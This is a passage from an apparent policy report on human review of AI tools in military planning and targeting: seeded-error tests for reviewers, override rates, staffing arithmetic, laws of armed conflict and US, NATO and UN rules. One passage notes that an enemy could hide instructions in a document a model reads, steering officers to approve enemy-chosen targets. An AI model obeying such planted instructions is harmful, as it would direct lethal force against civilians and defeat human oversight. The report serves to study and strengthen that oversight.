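Officers tend to use AI most outside their own speciality, so the person who drafts a section with it may lack the expertise to check it. A logistician should check the fuel estimates and an air-defence officer should check the interception rates, whoever wrote the prompts. Chapa and Cantu recommend set checkpoints, such as mission analysis and risk assessment, at which a team compares its own analysis with the AI's. They wanted to help teams get more out of the tool, but the checkpoints would also let specialists correct errors in one part of the plan before others build on it.

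Dividing the work does not by itself catch errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* found that people who saw the AI's two leading answers improved by 17 percentage points on questions the AI got right, but did not improve significantly on those it got wrong. People who answered component questions instead scored 25 points lower than this group where the AI was right and no better where it was wrong. A stronger reason to divide a plan is that specialists have knowledge the tool lacks. One officer should also be assigned only to check that the parts agree, for example whether the fuel table still includes a convoy that has turned back.

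Sometimes a staff has no specialist. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes a group at the Army's staff college that had no intelligence officer and used Claude to work out what the enemy was doing. After 40 reports, Claude put the chance of one enemy plan at 60 to 65 percent and of another at 30 to 35 percent. The students gave more weight than Claude did to bridging equipment that pointed to the second plan. They did not change its assessment, but watched which view later reports supported. The article does not say which view was right. When there is time, this is a good way to handle a disagreement because it preserves both judgements.

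### Keep the second check independent

A second reviewer adds little if both miss the same errors, and either may put in less effort because someone else is checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested pairs who searched images for rare targets. When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither reduced their effort, and the pairs found more targets than people working alone but also raised more false alarms. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time searching, but they still found about as many targets as the first inspectors, with fewer false alarms.

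Reviewers may catch fewer errors when a machine has checked the work first. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on circuit boards, and half of them saw boards that a robot had already marked. The robot was right for three rounds and then missed five defects. Students checking after the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups looked at nearly all of every board, so the difference would not have shown up in a log of what each reviewer opened.

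Results from real screening programmes are less dramatic. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) covered 1.1 million women in England. Two readers examined each woman's mammograms in turn. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman attending for the first time, the second agreed 75 percent of the time if they could see that decision and 70 percent if they could not. Hiding the decision made no clear difference to the number of cancers found. The clinics chose for themselves whether to hide it, so other differences between them may have affected the results.

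A second reader finds problems the first missed, but also raises more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first readers found 616 cancers in 99,013 mammograms. Second readers, who could not see the first decisions, recalled another 612 women for tests, of whom 82 had cancer and 530 were healthy.

Under pressure, reviewers can end up signing for a second check without really doing it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that nurses carried out required double checks on between about half and nearly all doses, and that there is still not enough evidence that double checks reduce errors. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes second checks on children's wards as "performative at best". One nurse explained that a dose "was right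 on Wednesday, it's still right today". Reviewers who reason the same way about a military plan can miss data that has gone out of date.

A second officer should receive the order, the source records and the question, but not the tool's answer or the first officer's. If the two officers disagree, a third decides, as in the English screening programme. The second review doubles the hours, so it makes sense only for the parts of a plan where a mistake would do the most harm.

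### Show sources, dates and ranges

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the US advocacy group ARI, describes a hypothetical naval officer whose screen gives a target a confidence score of 94 percent. She has time to read the score but not to ask what accounts for the other 6 percent. A more useful display would show the main source of doubt, for example that the radio signal may not come from the ship in the photograph.

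Sources seem to help more than explanations when the tool is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people judged wrong answers most accurately when they saw sources without an explanation. For correct answers, sources with an explanation worked best. Since a reviewer does not know which answers are wrong, a sensible compromise is to show the sources first and the explanation on request, though reviewers still need to open the sources.

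A clearer display can also make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed small but important errors in a long list of an agent's steps. An interface built for the study set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt surer of themselves, but they were no more accurate. A headquarters should therefore test a new display on plans with known errors before buying it, rather than rely on whether officers like it.

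Some changes take little effort. "400,000 litres, counted four days ago" is far more informative to a logistician than "400,000 litres". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing a range instead of a single figure. If a loss estimate reads "half a ship to three, depending on the enemy salvo", the reviewer can also see what to check. Noll and McConnell's group told Claude to cite its sources and to stop and ask when information was missing or contradictory. Such instructions are worth giving, but a model may not follow them.

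### Train reviewers on realistic failures

People use a tool less after seeing it fail, but they don't necessarily use it more wisely. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) gave 577 people an AI that drew diagrams and made errors 10, 30 or 50 percent of the time. People who saw more errors used it less, but errors on easy tasks did not put them off significantly more than errors on hard ones. A training session that only shows officers a tool's errors may make them warier of all its output, including the parts it does well.

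Practice on specific errors works better, but the benefit may be limited to those kinds of error. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a rare letter T among Ls. The students found more of the Ts in the regular displays when the researchers mixed in extra displays that contained a T and gave feedback on those. When there were two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. By analogy, a staff that practises on bad arithmetic may get better only at catching bad arithmetic, so its exercises also need to include errors such as old stock counts, missing berths and invented barges.

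An exercise can also show a staff what to practise. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff worked through a simulated drug administration that contained eight planted hazards. They caught or avoided a median of six, but only 55 percent noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form. A good overall score can therefore include a serious miss. Staff also completed a median of only one of the seven steps in the double check.

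### Decide who may stop an action

Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship when aircraft were reportedly already in the air, so it is possible to stop an operation even at a late stage. But before the Minab strike, senior commanders reportedly ignored warnings about old data because they did not want to delay the target lists.

One workable rule is that any reviewer can put an item on hold, but only a named commander can release it, and must give a written reason. The rule will delay some good actions. In the earlier example, a reviewer who rejected 5 percent of good recommendations held up about 49 of them while stopping 18 bad ones.

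Reviewers also have to be willing to use the rule. Zhao and colleagues cite research suggesting that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's preparation, and a lieutenant may be similarly hesitant to question a colonel's target list. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that overriding a machine should not harm a person's career, even where managers measure throughput. If a headquarters ranks its cells by targets processed per hour, every hold counts against the person who ordered it.

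Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* proposes temporarily suspending a system in comparable missions, and holding an independent review, when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. Suspending the tool, rather than stopping a single strike, would keep the same fault from causing a second strike while investigators look for it. But a suspension could also take away a force's main targeting system in the first days of a war, and an enemy could try to trigger one with false reports. Commanders will be much more willing to suspend a tool if their staff can work without it.

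### When to work without the machine

Staffs should not use a language model for a task that ordinary software does reliably, such as calculating movement times. They should also do the work themselves if checking the model's output would take as long, or if nobody at the headquarters could tell a good answer from a bad one.

Planning is also useful apart from the plan it produces. Wilcox and Pfaff quote Eisenhower's remark that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable" and conclude that taking people out of key steps reduces this benefit. An officer who has argued about a convoy's route knows which alternatives the staff rejected and can find another route if a bridge becomes unusable, while an officer who only approved the route has to start again.

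Estimating first also requires officers to keep their estimating skills. Regular exercises without AI would maintain those skills and give the staff a baseline for its own error rate. Planning without AI is slow, as the manual teams in the staff-college wargame found, so a headquarters might reserve it for training and for the few decisions its commander most needs to understand.

### How many reviewers it takes

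Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether it is enough depends largely on how many people approve the decisions. The Iran campaign began with roughly 1,000 targets in 24 hours and averaged about 342 strikes a day. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book, *Project Maven*, for a pace of 5,000 targets in a day. The table shows what it would take to review each target.

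| Cases per day | Person-hours at 20 seconds each | Person-hours at 20 minutes each | Seats filled around the clock at 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 342 | 1.9 | 114 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 333 | 14 |
| 5,000 | 27.8 | 1,667 | 70 |

An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target could approve the first day's targets in less than a shift. If each review took 20 minutes, the headquarters would need 14 reviewers on duty at all times, or 42 people working eight-hour shifts, with almost no slack. If reviewers spend 80 percent of their time reviewing, it would need 18 on duty, and an independent second check on every target would double that number.

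Kane and Chaudhry do not say how many people reviewed the first day's targets or for how long. A force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day can probably find 42 reviewers, but it may struggle to find that many who can read imagery and have access to the right databases. Reviewing 5,000 targets a day to the same standard would take 210 people, and a commander would have to cut either the number of targets or the time spent on each.

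The twenty-minute figure is an assumption. In that time, a reviewer can open the source record, compare it with a recent image and search a map for schools and clinics, but cannot arrange a new observation.

A tool that is good at identifying its own doubtful cases can reduce the number of reviews needed, even if it is no more accurate overall. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 percent of one system's work and 29.6 percent of the other's. Over 1,000 targets, the difference would be 96 reviews, or 32 hours at 20 minutes each. Buyers should therefore ask how well a tool identifies its doubtful cases.

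### Sort cases by consequence

When time is short, it is wasteful to spend the same amount on every case. Suppose a staff divides 1,000 targets into 150 where a mistake could kill many civilians, 350 with some risk and 500 in open country. If it spends an hour on each target in the first group, 20 minutes on each in the second and five minutes on each in the third, the review takes 308 hours. Spending 20 minutes on every target would take 25 hours more.

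An error can put a case in the wrong group. The database listed the Minab school as part of a naval base, so a sort based on that label could have put it in the group that gets five minutes of review. The sort should use information that does not come from the label, such as the age of the record and the distance to the nearest home, school or clinic on a civilian map. The staff can use the 25 spare hours to review 25 randomly chosen targets from the lowest group for a full hour each. If any of them is a school, the sort has failed and the staff need to review the whole group again.

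Commanders can set the rules for review before they are under time pressure. *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, by the US watchdog group POGO, explains that in the first phase of the US targeting cycle the commander sets the criteria for time-sensitive targets and delegates responsibilities. The commander could use the same guidance to specify which cases always need a second reviewer and which can go ahead after a single review.

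### Measure reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that someone inserts to see whether reviewers find it. None of the staff trials used seeded errors, but airports use them every day. Threat image projection puts a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, and the system records whether the screener reports it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of these images. At many airports under EU rules, a screener who falls below a minimum detection rate has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

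*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI companies have tested their automated monitors with planted failures, but that nobody has run or published a comparable test of the human reviewers who back them up. The paper proposes measuring the share of deliberately flawed AI proposals that staff override.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing AI judgement in science that would also suit a supply plan:

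1. Work out the right answer independently and keep a verified copy of the plan.
2. Make one change, such as moving the second convoy from day 5 to day 7.
3. Ask some reviewers simply to review the plan, and others explicitly to look for errors.
4. Have them recalculate the figures and quote the line where the plan goes wrong.
5. Record how long they took and which records they could open.

The third step matters because people look harder when they expect a test. Pistillo and colleagues warn that, for this reason, seeded tests probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors in real work.

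Planted errors also have to be hard enough to find. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but AI models found the first versions too easily for the test to be useful. To make good errors, they had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. The equivalent in a supply plan is removing the line that says the pier has two berths.

Planted test items can look unrealistic even in airport screening. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images, and 34 percent of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. For military reviews, the best errors to plant are probably real ones from past plans. They should be planted in exercises or copies of old plans, and each one should be recorded in a register, because a planted error that slips through a live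 review could become an order.

A reviewer who catches all 30 seeded errors in a test may still miss nearly one error in ten. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 30 is (1 − m)³⁰, which falls to 5 percent when m is 9.5 percent. The test therefore shows, at 95 percent confidence, only that the miss rate is below 9.5 percent. At the same confidence level, a reviewer would have to catch 59 seeded errors in a row to show a miss rate below 5 percent, and 299 to show one below 1 percent.

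The result also applies only to the kinds of error in the test. If the 30 seeds consist of five errors of each of six kinds, a reviewer who catches all five stale records could still miss up to 45 percent of stale records in the long run. A staff can pool results from many reviewers to get a more precise estimate for each kind of error, though one very poor reviewer may not be visible in the average.

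### Read the override rate with care

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If officers reject 1.8 percent of a tool's recommendations, the tool may be very good or the officers may not be paying attention. The table gives an example of each. For simplicity, neither reviewer ever rejects a good recommendation.

| | Good tool, attentive reviewer | Poor tool, inattentive reviewer |
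|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | 20 | 180 |
| Overrides | 18 | 18 |
| Errors approved | 2 | 162 |
| Seeded errors caught, out of 50 | About 45 | About 5 |

The first three rows have very different implications for the plan, but a headquarters normally sees only the second. Seeded errors show how often the reviewer misses an error. The tool's error rate is then roughly the override rate divided by the share of seeds caught, which is 1.8 / 0.9 = 2 percent for the good tool and 1.8 / 0.1 = 18 percent for the poor one. If the seeds are easier to find than the real errors, this calculation will make the tool look better than it is.

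A high override rate is also ambiguous, because the tool may be bad or officers may distrust machines. The staff can add recommendations it knows are correct to measure how often reviewers reject good ones, then subtract those rejections before estimating the tool's error rate. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends asking people for a reason when they agree with the machine as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of approvals. An override target would be counterproductive because officers could meet it by rejecting good recommendations.

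### Does slower review cost lives?

Combat sometimes leaves too little time for human review. ARI proposes a minimum of five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack, but exempts defences against incoming rockets and shells, which have only milliseconds or seconds to act. It also concedes that a delay could give an advantage to an enemy whose weapons have no such delay. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, doubts that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency would be useful in a war with China, given its pace and scale.

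Mobile missile launchers are the hardest case. Suppose 3 percent of 1,000 reported launchers are something else, reviewers catch 60 percent of these mistakes, and half of the real launchers drive away during a 20-minute review. The review prevents 18 mistaken strikes and lets 485 launchers escape, about 27 for each mistaken strike it prevents. If those launchers are about to fire at a city, a commander could reasonably choose a much shorter review.

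The same check adds almost no delay for a fixed building, because staff can do it in advance. The Minab school had been separate from the naval base for about ten years, and staff could have reviewed it at any time. Reviewing 1,000 fixed sites over the ten days before a campaign takes about 33 person-hours a day, which five people can do in a normal shift. They would need to check each site again shortly before the strike, mainly for changes. Central Command has tightened its reviews of planned targets since the strike, so it evidently thinks some delay is acceptable.

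Rushed decisions can also kill friendly forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet. According to ARI, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. ARI bases its five-second minimum partly on studies showing that drivers taking back control of automated cars need at least three seconds to grasp what is happening. Five seconds may be enough to notice that something is odd, but not to check a database. ARI recommends longer periods where harm is irreversible or many civilians are nearby.

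Most staff work leaves time for review. In the staff college's mission-analysis experiment, the AI team took two hours and the human staff took about five. An hour of review by all 14 officers on the human staff would have raised the AI team's total to three hours.

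## How to judge whether oversight was adequate under law and policy

An investigator has to find out what the approving officer did with the time and information available, because the outcome of a strike alone doesn't show whether the officer was careful. The law of armed conflict sets duties for the people who plan and decide on attacks, and these are the same whether a target came from a language model or a colleague. Much less law applies to the software itself, and the main US policy on autonomy covers weapons, not planning tools.

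### What the law requires of the person who approves a strike

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the duties in the most detail. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the basic rules below as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty.

*Distinction* means attacking only fighters and military objectives. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is one or the other. If there is doubt about whether a building such as a school or a house has a military use, the protocol requires the attacker to presume that it does not.

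*Proportionality* forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A planning tool may estimate both the harm and the advantage. If it wrongly lists a warehouse as empty, or predicts that destroying a radar will save two ships when it will save none, the officer is weighing wrong figures. Even with correct figures, the officer still has to judge whether the harm is excessive, because the law provides no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

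*Feasible precautions* are those that are practicable in the circumstances, taking account of both humanitarian and military considerations. Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) that a force that chooses a fast AI-enabled method cannot then plead lack of time. This reading is persuasive but not a settled rule, and it fits planned strikes on fixed buildings better than strikes on mobile missile launchers, where the enemy determines how much time is available.

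The duty to check also continues after approval. An attacker has to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one.

Courts judge a commander's decision by what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information. In 1948 a US tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully destroying property in northern Norway because he had honestly but mistakenly believed that Soviet troops were close behind him. In the 2003 trial judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available.

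Whether an officer made "reasonable use" of the available information depends partly on how much time they had and what the screen showed. An officer who had an hour to review a 12-year-old record, with its date on the screen, cannot be excused for not looking at the date. If the screen hid the date and nobody had mentioned a problem, the officer may have acted reasonably, and the investigator should examine the actions of whoever designed the screen or left the record uncorrected. The duties apply to everyone who plans or decides on an attack, which can be dozens of people in a large headquarters.

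A tool's known error rate also affects what is reasonable. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 90 percent of the targets an Israeli AI system identified were legitimate. An officer who receives 100 names from such a system can expect about ten to be wrong, without knowing which. The law sets no percentage threshold for how certain an attacker must be. But the duty to verify applies to each attack, so a brief glance is much harder to defend when the officer knows the error rate is this high.

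Inadequate oversight is not necessarily a crime. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, whereas a state can breach its duty to take precautions through carelessness. Many planning errors fall outside these rules. If a garrison runs out of fuel because an AI tool's plan included a barge that didn't exist, an inquiry would apply military regulations and professional standards instead, though it could ask most of the same questions.

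### Whether weapons reviews reach decision support

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. A new missile clearly needs this review, but it is less clear whether a tool that recommends where to send the missile does.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make legal reviews of decision support systems mandatory, because "method" is a broader word than "weapon" and a force that picks 1,000 targets a day from a ranked list is fighting differently from one whose analysts build each target folder by hand. One can argue against this that the software harms no one until a person acts on it, and that armies buy maps, radios and binoculars without a legal review even though these also shape attacks.

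The case for a review is stronger for a targeting tool than for one that schedules fuel convoys. Before a war, lawyers could find out whether the targeting tool shows the age of its records and how often it mistakes civilian buildings for military ones. An officer with one target on the screen cannot do this. The lawyers would need good test results, but Human Rights Watch warns that testing is not keeping up with adoption, and that tests and simulations give only a partial picture of how an AI system may fail.

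### What Directive 3000.09 requires and leaves out

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced the 2012 version. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

The directive's central rule is that these weapons must be designed to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for reusing this wording from 2012 without making it clearer. The wording gives an investigator no measurable standard, though some flexibility is useful because a level of judgement that suits a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles would not suit a planned strike on a building.

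Other requirements are more concrete:

- The weapon must pass realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, and changes to it require further testing.
- It must complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions off.
- The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgement over it.
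- Lawyers must review it.
- Three senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need.

None of this applies to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive therefore excludes decision-support tools. They also argue that policymakers have neglected these tools because they wrongly assume that a tool that only recommends an attack preserves human judgement.

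The boundary is not entirely clear. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon system includes weapon systems that identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritise selected ones. Maven does much of this. A lawyer could therefore argue that targeting software is part of the weapons it serves, but the more natural reading is that Maven is separate, because it sends recommendations to headquarters that command many kinds of weapon.

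Winning that argument would also have a limited effect, because semi-autonomous weapons need testing, training and legal review but not approval by the three senior officials. The directive would still not cover supply plans or loss estimates for a staff wargame.

Because of the exclusion, the Pentagon can replace the language model inside a planning tool without a new senior review under the directive. An approved autonomous weapon may need one if developers substantially alter its algorithms.

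Planning tools are still subject to some policy. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which the directive reprints, refer to the department's AI capabilities in general. They make personnel responsible for how they use AI and call for auditable methods and testing throughout a system's life. The Pentagon's instruction on modelling and simulation requires combat models to be validated. An investigator can cite both, but neither specifies what an officer has to check before approving a target.

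### Changes under way in Washington

US policy in 2026 has pushed for faster adoption of military AI. On 9 January, the Pentagon issued a strategy titled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president had directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

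Section 1533 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways.

The bill for fiscal year 2027 could go further. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require systems to allow supervision and intervention, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would create a new repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

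*Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Senator Mark Kelly's provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, urges Congress to put robust safeguards in the final bill in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

The House passed its version on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed on. The announcement does not mention AI, and negotiators can drop or rewrite a committee's provisions, so the June draft is not a reliable guide to the final law. Whether the bill covers a tool such as Maven depends on how it defines the systems it regulates.

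### British, NATO and UN rules

British and NATO principles apply to military AI in general, so they cover planning tools. NATO adopted six principles in October 2021, including clear human responsibility and traceability. The British principles, published in June 2022, call for clearly defined means of human control throughout a system's life. Neither set contains a standard for how old a record may be or how long a review should take.

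Human Rights Watch reports that the British Army contracted for ASGARD, a digital targeting system, in January 2025 and deployed a prototype at a NATO exercise in Estonia about four months later. The system was meant to cut targeting time from hours or days to minutes, and it reportedly has a human in the loop.

UN General Assembly resolution 80/58 of 1 December 2025 led to informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva in June 2026. These exchanges could not bind any state. The earlier international statements, including a US-led declaration from 2023 and the Paris declaration of 2025, are not binding either. Human Rights Watch objects that their references to "responsibility" are so general that they may obscure duties states already have. A separate group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons, but a ban on those weapons would not restrict a tool that only recommends targets.

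### Questions an investigator can answer from records

None of these rules gives a checklist for reviewing an AI recommendation, but an investigator can derive one from the legal duties.

| Question | Records to request | Sign of a poor review |
|---|---|---|
| What did the approver see? | The screen or briefing, the prompt and the model's version | A confidence score with no source |
| How old were the data? | Dates of the image, its interpretation and the last correction | Only the date of the last routine review |
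| How long did the review take? | Times of opening and approval | Less time than it takes to read the entry |
| What else did the staff consult? | Searches, calls, imagery requests and legal advice | Every source repeats the same database |
| Could the approver refuse? | Orders, deadlines and the results of earlier refusals | Refusal needed permission but approval did not |
| What followed earlier errors? | Incident reports, corrections and changes to the tool | The same fault recurred |

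The staff has to save what the approver saw at the time, because rerunning the same prompt will not recreate the original recommendation if the Pentagon has since replaced the model. The investigator also needs the tool's full output, including anything it ranked too low to appear on the approver's screen.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want tools to keep readable traces of their reasoning. These are worth having, but a list of the documents the tool retrieved is better evidence than a model's own account of its reasoning. Küsters and Conradie use the term "human beyond the loop" for a system whose actions nobody can reconstruct or audit afterwards. Even if a commander carefully approved each of such a system's targets, an investigator could not confirm it.

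An average review time can differ greatly from the time spent on a particular target. Suppose an officer approved 300 targets in a four-hour shift, an average of 48 seconds each. The log might show that 290 took 20 seconds each and ten took a little over 14 minutes each. If the mistaken target was one of the ten, the officer may have examined it closely. The log may also count time when the entry was open but the officer was on the telephone about something else, so the investigator should compare the logged time with the officer's searches and calls.

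An approver with formal authority to refuse may still have been unable to do so in practice. Küsters and Conradie point out that a reviewer has little reason to exercise control if superiors reward the number of targets and rarely penalise errors. An absence of refusals proves little by itself, but the investigator can also compare the steps required to approve and to refuse. If approval took one click while refusal took a written justification and a call to a colonel, the procedure favoured approval.

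Earlier errors show what a reasonable officer should have expected. A first mistake caused by an old label may have been hard to foresee, but after several such mistakes the staff knows to check the dates, and a commander who changed nothing has much less excuse. Near misses count too, such as when officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. An incident repository like the one in the Senate draft would make near misses easier to find.

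Oversight can be inadequate even when the reviewing officer is not at fault. Suppose an officer spends 20 minutes on a target, asks for a recent image and is told that none will be available before the deadline. The tool does not show that the building's label is 12 years old, and the strike hits a clinic. The officer may have done everything feasible, but the headquarters did not if it could have moved the deadline or displayed the label's date.

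### The case for a trained person's approval

Supporters of human approval need only show that a trained officer catches some errors that software and testing miss. The evidence includes the section chiefs of the 101st Airborne's brigade, who caught errors in their AI-drafted orders, and West Point cadets, who seldom switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice. A person can also recognise when a situation no longer resembles the one in which engineers tested the tool, for example because families have moved into a warehouse.

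Requiring one named officer to approve a strike also makes that officer responsible for it. The officer then has a duty to examine the strike, the power to refuse it and a reason to do both. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend designating an accountable person for every engagement in which AI generates targets or recommends lethal force. Deciding whether civilian harm would be excessive, the law's most difficult question, also requires a judgement about values, so a tool's past accuracy does not justify leaving the decision to it.

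People also kill the wrong targets without AI. Ramos (2026), a veteran of a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People* on the grounds that people can answer for such mistakes and learn from them, even though they still make them.

This position depends heavily on the word "trained". The directive requires the services to certify operators of autonomous weapons, but not officers who use planning tools. The officers in the staff college's November 2025 wargame had two hours of training. Someone who believes in human approval should therefore be dissatisfied with many current reviews.

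### The case that approval is often nominal

Küsters and Conradie argue that the United States and Israel both meet the human-in-the-loop requirement on paper, since people can veto each target, but have arranged the work so that real control is unlikely. They use two conditions from the philosophy of technology. *Tracking* requires the system's behaviour to follow relevant human reasons, and *tracing* requires an identifiable person who understands the system well enough to be morally responsible for its use. Even a conscientious officer meets neither condition if they approve a name without knowing why the tool flagged it.

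If an enemy feeds false sensor data into the tool, or hides instructions in a document that the model reads, the officer may approve a target that the enemy has in effect chosen. The approval would look the same in the log as any other.

Human Rights Watch also argues that an officer who cannot see that a tool's inferences are unreliable is applying the law to a picture of the situation they cannot test. It cites one Israeli officer's reported description of himself as a rubber stamp. The group calls for a moratorium on basing targeting decisions on AI until states ensure, among other things, that the systems' speed and scale stay within their users' cognitive limits.

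Küsters and Conradie favour less drastic remedies, including training against automation bias, access to the tool's reasoning and a minimum review period before anyone can act on a recommendation. They note that urgency did not prevent review in the cases they discuss. This is convincing for Minab, which was a fixed site. Their claim that Claude almost certainly identified the school as a target is weaker, because press accounts disagree about Claude's role, but their argument about nominal approval does not depend on that claim.

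On one view, human control is meaningful only if outcomes match human values, whatever the process. The law instead uses a reasonable-commander standard. An officer can meet it by taking every feasible precaution, yet still hit a clinic that moved into the building the day before. An investigator should say which standard a finding uses, since the same strike can pass one and fail the other.

### The case for control before use

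People can also exercise control before an operation, when they have months rather than seconds. Engineers measure how often a system fails, and commanders limit where, when and against what it may operate. The directive already accepts this approach for autonomous weapons that have passed their tests and reviews. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles has little choice but to rely on these earlier controls.

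A planning tool only recommends, so a person still approves its output. The argument is that this person may rely on earlier tests and limits instead of checking each item. For example, a headquarters could block every target that has a record more than two years old, or that lies near a school on a civilian map, until someone obtains a new image. The rule would apply equally to the first and the thousandth target of the day. Küsters and Conradie themselves accept that lower-risk systems may rely more on design, testing and regulation than on real-time oversight.

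The main difficulty is proving that the tests are good enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that a tool is wrong less than once in 1,000 recommendations, testers need about 3,000 consecutive correct results. Even at that error rate, a force that strikes 1,000 targets a day could expect to strike about one wrong target a day. The result would hold only for the same model in similar conditions. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be a poor guide to another. Independent testing may also become scarcer. The Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational test office responsible for checking the systems it covers, but the Arms Control Association reports that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

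### Facts that would narrow the disagreement

Some of the disagreement is moral, because a person who believes that a human must decide on every killing will not accept a machine making that decision even if it makes fewer mistakes. But much of it concerns facts: how many errors reviewers catch at wartime speed, whether they can refuse without harming their careers, whether the enemy or the headquarters sets the deadline, and whether test results still apply in a new war.

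Suppose a tool recommends 1,000 targets, 30 of them wrong, and fixed limits would block 20 of those 30. The table shows how many wrong targets get through, assuming reviewers do equally well on the errors the limits miss.

| Review of each target | Errors approved without limits | Errors approved with limits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 10 |
| Reviewer misses 90 percent | 27 | 9 |
| Reviewer misses 40 percent | 12 | 4 |

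If reviewers miss 90 percent of errors, they catch only one of the ten that the limits let through, so their approval is close to a formality and the limits provide nearly all the protection. If they miss 40 percent, they catch six, which could mean six fewer strikes on civilians. The comparison should also account for the limits delaying strikes on some legitimate targets. An investigator cannot tell which miss rate applies from the records of a single strike, and would need results from seeded tests of the same reviewers, working at the same speed.
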